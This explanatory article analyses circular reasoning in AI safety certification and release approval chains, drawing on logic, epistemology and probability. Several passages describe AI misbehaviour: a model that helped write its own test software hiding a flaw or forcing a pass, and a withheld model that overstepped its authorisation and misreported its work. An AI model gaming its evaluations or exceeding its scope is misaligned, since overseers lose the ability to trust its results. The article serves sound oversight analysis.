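# Circular dependence in AI safety certification and deployment approval

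## Assessments, certificates and approval chains

Circular dependence in AI safety certification is a fault in the way companies and regulators approve AI systems. Approval usually takes several steps, each of which may use the result of an earlier one. For example, a developer may assess a new model, let its own staff use it, assess it again and then decide whether to release it to the public. The sequence of steps leading to permission to deploy is called an approval chain. The chain is circular when one of its results depends, directly or through other results, on the approval it is supposed to justify. In the simplest case, a company trusts a test because a trustworthy model wrote it, but considers the model trustworthy because it passed that test.

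### Assessors, certifiers and accreditation

An assessment is an examination that ends in a finding about a system, a test, a person or an organisation. A certificate communicates that finding to others. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, define certification as an attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. In their account, the applicant controls what is to be certified, the assessor examines it, the certifier issues the attestation, and the audience uses the attestation. For example, a corporation develops an AI system, a consulting firm assesses it, a government agency certifies it, and consumers consult the result before they buy.

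One actor can hold several of these roles. A company that certifies its own product is both applicant and certifier, which creates a conflict of interest. Audits and liability rules can sometimes reduce this conflict. A certificate can also be wrong about what it certifies. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment by qualified, independent assessors who read the applicant's documents and also gather their own evidence.

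An authorisation is a decision that permits a next step, such as internal use or public release. It may follow from an assessment but is separate from it. In April 2026, Anthropic published a long assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, together with its decision not to make the model generally available. Anthropic released the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work.

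Accreditation is one level higher, because it applies to the assessor. For example, an accreditation body examines a testing laboratory and formally recognises that its staff, equipment and methods are good enough for a particular kind of test. This is common in product regulation, but little comparable exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes outside review of the company's risk reports as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

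Assessments are also usually sorted by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is done by the developer. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a stake as a customer, such as a hospital that tries out a chatbot before signing a contract. A third-party assessment is done by a body that neither makes nor buys the product.

Developers do much of the testing of frontier models themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house and that outside evaluators' results contribute to its launch decision. The outside testers of the next version, 5.2, were the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and the nonprofit METR, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less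 sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to let assessors from four outside organisations work inside the company. They receive model checkpoints, source code and training data when an evaluation requires them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Third-party assessment takes different forms even within this programme. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire, another of the four, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish its findings. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can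 read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

### From training to release

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, and further training then makes it an assistant. Developers save copies during training, called snapshots or checkpoints, and start testing them well before training ends. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, in particular whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. Alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as whether it follows its instructions or misleads its users. For some capability tests, Anthropic uses an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without safeguards, because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. Part of the evidence about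 the released model therefore comes from a different version of it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the model runs in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, it is available to other people and organisations.

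The middle stage can last weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, which notes that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Internal use also produces evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks, during which staff observed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's alignment and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Testing and use can therefore alternate, so the usual order of the stages is only approximate.

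Large developers make the final deployment decision under a safety framework, a company document that names dangerous capabilities and the protections they require. At Anthropic, the decision rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the framework. OpenAI said in April 2025 that its Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

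A developer can refuse to approve a model for deployment. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. Its head of safety systems said the model had fallen short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

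A developer releases a model with a system card, in which it reports test results, describes the safeguards and explains the decision to deploy. A risk report covers a company's models together. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, assessing the overall level of risk and whether the benefits justify it. Internal specialists draft the report, other internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. That version requires outside review only when the report covers models that could dramatically accelerate research and the published text also omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, has also been able to request an outside review, according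 to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

Each system card states how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. For example, the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 builds on an August report that covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so a reader needs both documents to see the full grounds for the release.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Whoever writes one starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack", breaks it into smaller claims, and explains why the evidence supports each one. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and aerospace, car making and other safety-critical industries also use it.

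Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases deserve the name. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case with the design and maintain it until the system is retired, whereas much of the work on AI justifies a system after development, on the ground that testers found nothing wrong. They contrast this with an aircraft engine, which is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. They also warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what the organisation had already decided. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Even an imperfect safety case can help reveal circular dependence, because its author has to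 write down which finding supports which.

### Order, reliance and permission

Two steps in an approval chain can be related in several ways, which are easy to confuse. The simplest is order in time. Suppose staff begin to use a model in March, and an outside laboratory tests it in April with its own questions. The test comes later but doesn't depend on the review that approved staff use, so its result would stand even if that review had been careless.

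One finding relies on another if it would lose its evidential support should the other turn out to be false. For example, one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 required the model to design DNA fragments that assemble into dangerous viruses and get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. The model met all five grading criteria for one of the ten viruses. Any conclusion about danger from that score relies on a second finding, that the grading is sound. Anthropic has doubts about this because the automatic scoring may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus. These doubts weaken the support the score provides, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic intends to drop the test.

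An earlier decision can also rely on a later finding. Anthropic's policy requires risk reports to discuss whether earlier decisions to use certain models internally still appear reasonable in light of later information. The later finding then supports or undermines the earlier decision. Circular reliance is possible only because reliance can run backward in time, since no step can come both before and after another.

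A decision permits a step when the law or a company's own procedures forbid taking that step without it. *Certified Safe* (2024) shows the legal form most clearly. It proposes approval regulation for large AI models, under which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. The United States already regulates aircraft and medicines this way. For large AI models, the regulator would first grant a training authorisation. During training, it would set the requirements for deployment, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments. If satisfied with the results, the regulator would issue a deployment card with the conditions of use.

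In this scheme the training authorisation permits the later steps but is not evidence about their outcome. The regulator grants it before the model exists, so the case for deployment has to come from experiments on the finished model. Permission is commonly given without such evidence. Evidence also commonly comes from parties whose permission isn't required. For example, an outside evaluator's report may strongly influence a release decision that the company was free to make without it. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice call for plans and risk reports on internal use. This is less than a requirement to obtain a regulator's consent.

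### A running example: I, T and E

Suppose a company trains a new model and carries out an internal-use review, I, to decide whether its staff may use it. The model passes, and engineers use it to help write test software, T. The company later uses T to run a release evaluation, E. The model passes E, and under the company's rules that result approves it for deployment.

The set-up is realistic. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, and that code could include test software.

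All three relations appear here. I comes first in time, then T, then E. I gives permission for staff use and E for release, while T permits nothing. E clearly relies on the soundness of T, because a good result in E means little if the software records dangerous answers as harmless. Whether T relies on I is still open. The answer depends on the company's reason for believing that the software works, not on the historical fact that the software would not exist without permission from I.

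Suppose each step has its own evidence. Step I rests on sandbox trials that people designed and scored without the model's help. For step T, engineers read the code line by line and run the software on 100 transcripts in which specialists have marked every harmful answer by hand. The software agrees with the specialists on 97 of them. Step E rests on the software's results for the final model and on a separate test by an outside laboratory. Now suppose step I reached the wrong conclusion because the reviewers overlooked the model's habit of taking shortcuts when it writes code. That would be a problem for the staff who used the model and a reason to check the software again, but the 97 correct results and the laboratory's test would still be valid. The evaluation therefore has support that doesn't depend on the model being trustworthy, even though the model helped build the software used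 to evaluate it. It is harder to say how thorough such checks must be when the model is capable enough to hide a flaw.

The position is weaker without the check on T. If the engineers trust the software only because the model was judged trustworthy in assessment I, then E relies on T and T relies on I, so a mistake in assessment I can carry through to the release decision. This is still an ordinary chain of reliance on earlier findings, and it is acceptable as long as assessment I has good support that doesn't depend on T or E. The chain becomes circular if the company can defend assessment I only by citing E.

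## What makes an approval chain circular

A company could end up defending its internal-use review with circular reasoning if it ran too few sandbox trials or if nobody kept the results. Each finding would still have a reason behind it, but the reasons would eventually lead back to the starting point.

An approval chain is circular when one of its findings relies on itself. A finding can do this directly, as when the only evidence for a certificate is the certificate. The reliance can also run through documents from several organisations, none of which has seen the whole loop.

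### The reliance graph

A reliance graph is a diagram of these paths. Each finding is a point, and an arrow runs from it to whatever it relies on. In the running example, E is the finding that the model is safe to release, T is the finding that the test software works, and I is the finding that the model is trustworthy enough for staff to use. Arrows run from E to T, from T to I, and from I back to E.

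A point with no outgoing arrow is an anchor if it is evidence or authority that relies on nothing in the chain it supports. Transcripts that specialists marked by hand, without the model's help, can be an anchor. A claim that nobody has supported also has no outgoing arrow, but it is only an assumption. A finding is grounded if a reviewer can trace its support back to anchors without passing through the finding itself.

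A reviewer can search for circles in four steps:

1. List the findings. Each entry should state the model version and the date, and entries that make the same claim in different words should become one.
2. Draw an arrow from each finding to everything the company cites in support of it. At this stage it is often unclear which citations are indispensable, so the reviewer includes them all.
3. Find every group of findings that can all reach one another along the arrows. Standard software does this quickly, even for thousands of findings.
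4. For each group, ask whether any member has enough support from outside the group to stand without the others. If one does, mark it as grounded and see which others now follow from it. If none does, the whole group is ungrounded.

A group found in step 3 is only suspected of being circular, because the company may have cited more than it needed. Step 4 is to examine the group as a whole, because checking its members one at a time can also miss circularity. Suppose T could rest on either of two internal reviews, both of which rely on E. If either review were removed, T could rest on the other, so neither is indispensable, but T still has no support from outside the group.

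Different wording can hide a circle in step 1. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) give the example of an argument that a system is safe because its development process meets a standard, and that the process meets the standard because the system is safe. In a complex argument, they add, the conclusion may be far from the premise that repeats it. Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language with separate symbols for claims and evidence. Software can already check that every path in such a drawing ends in evidence, but it does not interpret the text inside the symbols, so it treats one claim in two wordings as two claims. Yuan and colleagues propose translating the text into logical formulas, which would let a program recognise the repetition. Even then, an item labelled "evaluation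 results" might refer to a report that relies on the claim at the top of the drawing. The reviewer has to open that report and add its findings to the list.

Circles are also easy to miss when different people review different findings. In the example, E supports I, T supports E, and I supports T, so three departments that each check one file will all find a reason in it. *On Elementary Loops of Logic Programs* (2010) proves a general result of this kind for logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules that a computer can apply. In a minimal loop without outside support, every smaller part of the loop has support from outside that part, so the missing support is visible only to someone who examines the complete loop.

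### Deadlock and self-validation

The arrows in the circle can be written as rules. E is approved if T is, T is approved if I is, and I is approved if E is.

Suppose finding E requires finding T, T requires I, and I requires E. A reviewer who starts with nothing approved and adds whatever the rules allow never approves anything, an outcome called deadlock. A second reviewer, who starts with all three approved and removes any finding that lacks its support, removes nothing, which is called self-validation. Both reviewers applied the same rules correctly to the same evidence.

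Let S be the set of findings approved so far, and let F(S) be the set of findings that the rules support when exactly the members of S are approved. S is a fixed point if F(S) = S, meaning that another round of review would change nothing. The example has two fixed points. The least is the empty set, ∅, and the greatest is the full set, {I, T, E}. There are no others because any fixed point contains E exactly when it contains T, T exactly when it contains I, and I exactly when it contains E, so it must contain all three or none.

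The same holds for any finite list of findings, provided that a new approval never cancels an old one. Working up from no findings leads to the least fixed point, which contains exactly the grounded findings, and working down from all of them leads to the greatest fixed point. A finding that appears only in the greatest fixed point either belongs to an ungrounded circle or relies on one. For example, if a hospital adopts the model because of E, its decision is as ungrounded as the circle, but it isn't part of the circle because nothing there relies on it.

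When the two fixed points differ, the regime's default rule settles what the evidence leaves open. If the law forbids release until a regulator is satisfied, as in the approval regulation that *Certified Safe* proposes, nothing is approved at the start, and a circle produces deadlock. If approvals stand until someone shows a fault, the same circle produces self-validation. One regime can have both defaults, for example by requiring approval for each new model but letting a test laboratory keep its certificate until someone challenges it.

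Self-validation is harder to notice than deadlock, because every file contains a reason and no applicant is left waiting for an answer. Provisional approval, the usual way out of a deadlock, can also lead to self-validation. Suppose the company approves I provisionally for 30 days. Its engineers build the test software, accept it citing I, and run the release evaluation, which goes well. The company can now cite E in support of I. When the provisional approval lapses, a reviewer who checks only whether each finding has some support will leave all three in place.

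Computer scientists met this problem in the 1970s, when they wrote programs that had to revise their beliefs. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes a program that starts with x + y = 4. Given x = 1, it derives y = 3. Later it loses its source for x = 1 but receives y = 3 from another source, so it derives x = 1 again. If it then loses the second source too, a simple check of each belief finds no error, because x = 1 follows from y = 3 and y = 3 follows from x = 1. The program therefore keeps both beliefs with no outside reason for either.

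Doyle's remedy was to record a non-circular proof for every belief, which he called its well-founded support. The company's equivalent is to set aside all three approvals when the provisional one lapses and restore only those it can rebuild from anchors.

### When an outside audit helps

The next case adds H, a human audit of the test software by engineers and specialists. H is an anchor here because it doesn't rely on the model being trustworthy. Its effect depends on what else the company needs before it can accept T. The table compares the original rule with two new ones. Under all three, E needs T and I needs E.

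| Rule for accepting the test software | Approved, starting from nothing | Left, starting from everything |
|---|---|---|
| T needs I | Nothing | I, T, E |
| T needs either H or I | H, T, E, I | H, T, E, I |
| T needs both H and I | H | H, I, T, E |

If the audit H is enough on its own to establish T, every finding becomes grounded, because T supports E, and E now gives I the support it lacked. T would keep its support even if I were false, so it no longer relies on I, and the reviewer can delete the arrow between them. Both ways of working then reach the same result, so the default rule no longer matters.

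If T needs both H and I, the circle remains. A reviewer who starts by accepting nothing can add the audit but then gets stuck. A reviewer who starts by accepting everything again strikes out nothing, and the file looks better than before because it contains a competent human audit. This could easily happen in practice. The engineers might read the part of the software that scores answers, find the part that generates test questions too large to check, and accept that part because the model that wrote it passed the internal-use review. Their audit is sound for the code it covers, but the release decision still depends on the circle.

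An outside check therefore breaks a circle only if it can establish one of the findings by itself, though that finding doesn't have to be T. For example, if an outside laboratory's test were enough to establish E without the company's software, E would support I, and I together with H would support T. The company can test whether a check is enough by asking whether it would still accept the finding if it learned that the rest of the circle was wrong.

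The same question applies when support fails later. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, explains that a belief that loses one justification should be kept if an independent one remains, and dropped if none does. So if the internal-use review turned out to be careless, T and E would have to be dropped where T needed both H and I, but not where H alone was enough.

These rules treat support as all or nothing, but an audit usually makes a finding more or less probable. The difference matters in borderline cases, such as an audit that would justify a small trial but not a public release. The rule for T should therefore state which decision it is for, since H might be enough for one decision and not for another.

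### Origins in logic and safety engineering

The idea of a grounded finding comes from work on truth maintenance systems, the parts of a reasoning program that record the reasons for its beliefs and revise those beliefs when an assumption fails. The best-known account is *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979). Doyle later made the requirement exact in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (1983), where a set of beliefs is "finitely grounded" if each belief is the last item in a finite sequence, and every item in that sequence either belongs to the starting material or follows from earlier items.

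A reviewer can apply this definition with a numbered list. Each line may cite only anchors and lines above it. When the audit is enough for T, the list is easy to write:

1. The audit H found that the test software works.
2. T follows from line 1.
3. E follows from line 2.
4. I follows from line 3.

When T needs both H and I, no such list exists, because T would have to come after I, I after E, and E after T.

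Doyle also proved that an acceptable set of beliefs can never contain a smaller acceptable set that comes from the same starting material. This rules out self-validation. In the original example, without an audit, the empty set is acceptable, so {I, T, E} can't be. For the basic kind of justification, a computer can check whether a proposed set is acceptable in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of possible elements. Drawing up an honest list of findings is likely to be far more work than checking it.

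In these systems a belief is "in" if it has a valid justification and "out" if it doesn't. Doyle stressed that this isn't the same as true and false. Likewise, a circular approval chain shows only that the company hasn't yet given a sufficient reason to call the model safe, not that the model is dangerous.

Research on logic programs instead defined what lacks support. Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf (1991) used the notion of an unfounded set in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs*. *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models* defines a set as unfounded if every rule that could establish one of its members has a condition that already fails or is itself in the set. The set {I, T, E} meets this definition because the only rule for each member requires another member. It stops being unfounded when the audit alone can establish T, because that rule's only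 condition, H, holds and lies outside the set.

According to *A Well-Founded Semantics for FOL-Programs* (2014), the atoms, or basic statements, in an unfounded set can safely count as false because no derivation of them will ever succeed. *SLT-Resolution for the Well-Founded Semantics* defines the greatest unfounded set as the union of all unfounded sets. A reviewer can therefore remove every ungrounded finding at once, including the hospital's decision to adopt the model, without choosing where to break the circle. For rules like those in the example, the remaining findings are again the least fixed point.

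When rules contain "unless" or "not", a new approval can cancel an old one. Suppose that agency A reviews a model unless agency B does, and agency B reviews it unless agency A does. In Doyle's 1992 account, such a pair of rules has two acceptable states. Either A reviews the model or B does, and the rules don't determine which. Other rules have no acceptable state. For example, a regulation might exempt every unapproved model from review and treat every exempt model as approved, so that a model is approved exactly when it isn't. Doyle called such cases bugs and found that they came most often from confusing a lack of reasons for a belief with the belief being false.

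Safety engineers call this fault a circular argument. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists 33 fallacies that could undermine a safety case and puts "circular argument" and "circular definition" in their own category. A circular argument reasserts its claim as a premise. A circular definition makes the claim trivially true, as when a company defines a safe model as one that passes its release evaluation and then offers the pass as proof of safety. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer might check an argument's structure for circularity before asking whether its premises are relevant.

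Greenwell and colleagues also had two reviewers search three real safety cases for fallacies. The first covered a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically in European airspace, the second a radioactive-waste store in Swiss clay, and the third all of European air traffic management. The reviewers agreed on 29 fallacies in the first, 2 in the second and 14 in the third. More than half of the 29 were cases of using the wrong reasons, where the evidence didn't support the claim directly above it. The reviewers labelled none of the 45 fallacies as circular.

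This is weak evidence that circles are rare. For the two airspace cases, the reviewers read only the argument diagrams, nine pages of one and two pages of the other, so they couldn't have seen a circle that ran through other documents. In the aircraft-separation case, the two reviewers also recorded mostly different fallacies, 15 and 18 with only 4 in common, partly because one stopped marking an error that kept recurring. The review does show that professionally written, published safety cases can contain many reasoning errors that one careful reader misses.

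### Faults that resemble a circle

In an endless regress, each finding relies on a further one and the path never returns to an earlier one. Suppose a company checks its automated grader with a second grader, checks the second with a third, and promises always to build another. The support is no better than in a circle, because the path never reaches an anchor. *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models* describes unfounded sets as covering both loops and infinite chains. A real company has only a finite number of graders, so at any moment the series ends in an assumption, because nobody has checked the last grader. The company could try to finish the series by comparing the newest grader's scores with those of the first, but this creates a circle unless people have checked at least one of the graders by other means.

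A conflict of interest concerns who makes a finding and what they stand to gain from it. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that AI companies' oversight of their own systems isn't governance, and compares it to a soccer team refereeing its own match and drivers issuing their own licences. In Sawaf's view, the authority to judge must come from someone other than the party being judged.

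That is a strong argument about authority, but it doesn't settle whether a finding has good evidence. If a driver passes a road test with a qualified examiner and then prints a licence at home, the licence is invalid, but there is still good evidence that they can drive. Conversely, two certification bodies with no financial interest in each other or in the product form a circle if each accepts the other's certificate as its only evidence. Sawaf proposes a layer of judgement that is connected to the AI system while it runs but is structurally outside it. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the approval would still be circular if the only evidence that the layer worked came from the system it was judging.

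Shared errors come from common causes. Suppose a developer and an outside laboratory write their own questions for a model but score the answers with the same faulty software. Both tests rely on the software and neither relies on the other, so there is no circle. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than it appears, by an amount that depends on how probable the shared fault is. The reasoning becomes circular if someone questions the software and the developer's only defence is that two separate tests agreed, because trust in the software then relies on tests that themselves rely on the software.

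Testing a model again after engineers repair what failed doesn't make an approval chain circular, because the second result relies on how the new version behaved. That result therefore needs its own entry in the list of findings. A diagram that uses a single point called "evaluation" for both rounds would show a circle that doesn't exist. If the engineers used the same questions to make the repair, the second result may be weak, though still not circular, because the model could have learned the answers.

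A case in which the engineers also repair the test is harder to judge. Suppose the model fails 5 of 100 questions, and specialists who don't know how the model answered find that two of the five have wrong answer keys. Removing those two is a fair correction. But if the engineers remove all five because they already consider the model safe and think a safe model wouldn't fail a good question, they are assuming the model is safe to justify the test they use to show its safety.

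## Whether circular support can count as evidence

The advice to remove every ungrounded finding depends on the assumption that circular reasoning provides no support of its own. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether this is true, and some think that nobody could justify trusting their own eyesight without circular reasoning. Computer scientists have proved that certain forms of circular reasoning are sound.

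### Regress, circle and bare assumption

A person who defends a claim with a reason may then have to defend that reason too. The chain of reasons either goes on without end, returns to an earlier reason, or stops at something the person assumes. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient sceptic. Around AD 200, Sextus Empiricus described in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* five argument patterns, or "modes", that sceptics used to make people suspend judgement. Three of them are the regress, the circle and the bare assumption.

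In the circular mode, a proof needs confirmation from the thing it is supposed to prove. For example, someone might settle a dispute about what the senses show by appealing to the intellect, and then defend the intellect by appealing to the senses. Since neither can be established first, Sextus Empiricus concludes that we should suspend judgement about both. He also rejects assumptions as support, because an opponent can assume the opposite with the same right, and if assuming something could prove it, it would be simpler to assume the conclusion. *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* notes that the modes of circularity, assumption and regress work only in combination. Someone caught in a circle can offer a new reason, and someone facing a regress can stop at an assumption, so the sceptic needs all three modes to rule out every response.

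An anchor in an approval chain only has to be independent of the chain it supports. It may look like a bare assumption, since a reviewer who relies on transcripts marked by specialists has usually not proved that the specialists are competent. Their competence may need evidence too, such as their results on earlier cases with known answers, but that evidence doesn't come from the model. The trilemma also applies to every claim equally, so it can't help a regulator choose between a well-tested model and an untested one. The regulator needs to know whether a source can add to the case for its own reliability, which is a narrower question.

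### Alston on epistemic circularity

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gave this problem its modern name. An argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that people can get only by using that source.

His main example is sense perception. Suppose someone collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking, checks each one, and finds that 97% were true. None of the premises states that perception is reliable, but the checker had to look in order to check. Using a camera doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody must look at the photograph. Arguing that perception must be reliable because it lets us make successful predictions doesn't avoid it either, since we have to observe whether the predictions came true.

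Alston nevertheless thinks that such an argument can justify its conclusion. One objection is that the checker must already be justified in trusting perception before using it to establish the premises, so the argument adds nothing. Alston answers that if an ordinary perceptual belief is justified when it arises from experience in the normal way and there is no strong reason against it, then the checker is justified in each premise without first justifying the general claim that perception is reliable. The checker acts as though that claim were true, but doesn't yet need an argument for it.

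Alston argues that some condition must be enough to justify a belief simply because it holds. If looking justified a belief only when we also had a justified belief that looking is reliable, then that combination would need a further belief that it is reliable too, and so on without end.

He also grants that an epistemically circular argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source, because that person will doubt the premises too. He makes a more damaging concession in later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. He says that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its track record can be used to show that it is. This kind of argument therefore doesn't help us tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, as a certificate is meant to do.

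### The gauge that vouches for itself

Jonathan Vogel illustrated this worry with a much-discussed example in 2000. In Titelbaum's retelling in *Tell Me You Love Me*, Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge in her car but no reason to think it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full without ever looking inside, then notes that the reading matches the tank's contents. After many days of this, she has a perfect record of matches and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

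Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, so by this standard every step of her reasoning is justified. Vogel thought this result was absurd and concluded that reliabilism must be wrong. Philosophers call Roxanne's procedure bootstrapping.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is much wider. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered the principle that a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows it is reliable. Theories that reject the principle make knowledge too easy, because they let people use a source first and then learn from its results that it is reliable. But if people must know that a source is reliable before they use it, they can't gain any knowledge, because they could learn this only by using some source,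 which would need checking as well.

Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a version with coloured cards. I want to test my colour vision, so a friend holds up a card. It looks red, I conclude that it is red, and I give myself a point for getting it right. I know before we start that I will score a point every time, so the final score can't confirm anything. Cohen concedes that seeing steady colours counts slightly in my favour, since they might have flickered or changed. But a person who always sees red things as green would also see steady colours.

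Vogel proposed a rule against using a method to establish its own reliability. Cohen thinks this rule places the mistake too late in the argument. If I could know that I had named the colour of every card correctly, it would be strange to stop me from concluding that my colour vision is good. The mistake must come earlier, when I count a card as correct without an independent check.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, draws a more general conclusion from an imagined island where knights answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor asks a man whether he is a knight, and the man says yes. The visitor shouldn't believe him on that basis, since a knave would say the same. Barnett thinks the visitor shouldn't take the man's word on any subject without some prior reason to think him reliable, so the problem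 isn't that the man is talking about himself.

The answer can still carry a little information. If the visitor starts by thinking the three types equally likely, a yes raises the probability of a knight from one third to 0.4, because half of the fools would have said no. The probability of a knave also rises to 0.4, so the answer makes a fool less likely but doesn't help the visitor tell a knight from a knave.

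Titelbaum faults Roxanne's method for being a "no-lose investigation", one that might support a claim but could never count against it. In his illustration, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so he learns nothing from them even if they are all true. A release evaluation has this fault if the company knows that the model will pass whether or not it is safe.

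### The case for some circular support

The main reason to tolerate some circularity is that the alternative looks worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James Van Cleve's argument that we must either accept easy knowledge, which lets us use a source to establish its own reliability, or conclude that knowledge is impossible. Most philosophers would accept easy knowledge, but doing so gives no reason to trust Roxanne's fuel gauge, which she has checked only against its own readings, over a broken one.

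*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* offers assessors a more useful defence. It accepts that using a crystal ball to confirm itself is foolish, and that it is dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable only because the witness says so. But a critical listener can use a rich body of testimony to judge the witness who gives it. Suppose a woman describes an afternoon in a market, with times, prices, weather and the order in which the stalls closed. She could easily contradict herself in such a long account. If she doesn't, the listener has some reason to trust her, even though everything he has heard came from her.

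This seems right, but the support comes from the risk that she would be caught. Such support is also much better evidence against some kinds of error than others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvin Goldman's suggestion that if our eyesight failed at random, we would notice the mass of inconsistent beliefs it produced, but we might not notice a systematic failure. Similarly, a careless witness will probably contradict herself in a long account, but one who has prepared a consistent lie may not. An assessor who asks a model to explain its own test software can therefore catch confusion more easily than deliberate deception.

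Another defence holds that circular support is harmless as long as nobody has doubts. *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006) attributes a version of it to Michael Bergmann, who concedes that epistemically circular beliefs can't answer doubts about our faculties but argues that people don't have such doubts. This may be true of eyesight, but the defence helps much less in certification, because the assessor's job is to take the doubt seriously. Lynch and Silva argue more generally that accepting Alston's view has more drawbacks than he thought, because circular arguments are limited in further ways.

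### How much a pass is worth

Probability gives a way to measure what a result adds. Suppose an assessor thinks before testing that a system has a 0.90 probability of being safe. A sound test passes safe systems 95% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after a pass:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

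Of 1,000 such systems, on average 900 are safe, and 855 of those pass. The other 100 are unsafe, and 10 of them pass. So 855 of the 865 systems that pass are safe, and the probability that a passing system is safe is about 0.988.

Now suppose that the system helped to write the test, and that an unsafe system can use this to force a pass half the time. Anthropic acknowledged a risk of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that had helped debug the software used to evaluate it. Of the 100 unsafe systems, 50 force a pass, and 5 of the other 50 pass without interfering, so 55 unsafe systems pass in total. The probability that a system that passes is safe is now 855/(855 + 55), or about 0.940.

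If an unsafe system can always force a pass, all 100 unsafe systems pass. The probability that a passing system is safe becomes 855/(855 + 100), or about 0.895. This is slightly below the assessor's initial 0.90 because some safe systems fail and no unsafe ones do.

| An unsafe system can force a pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a fail |
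|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 0.988 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 55% | 0.940 | 0.500 |
| Always | 100% | 0.895 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that in the bottom row, a failure proves the system is safe, because only a safe system could fail. No company would read a failed test that way, which suggests that it shouldn't treat the pass as reassuring either.

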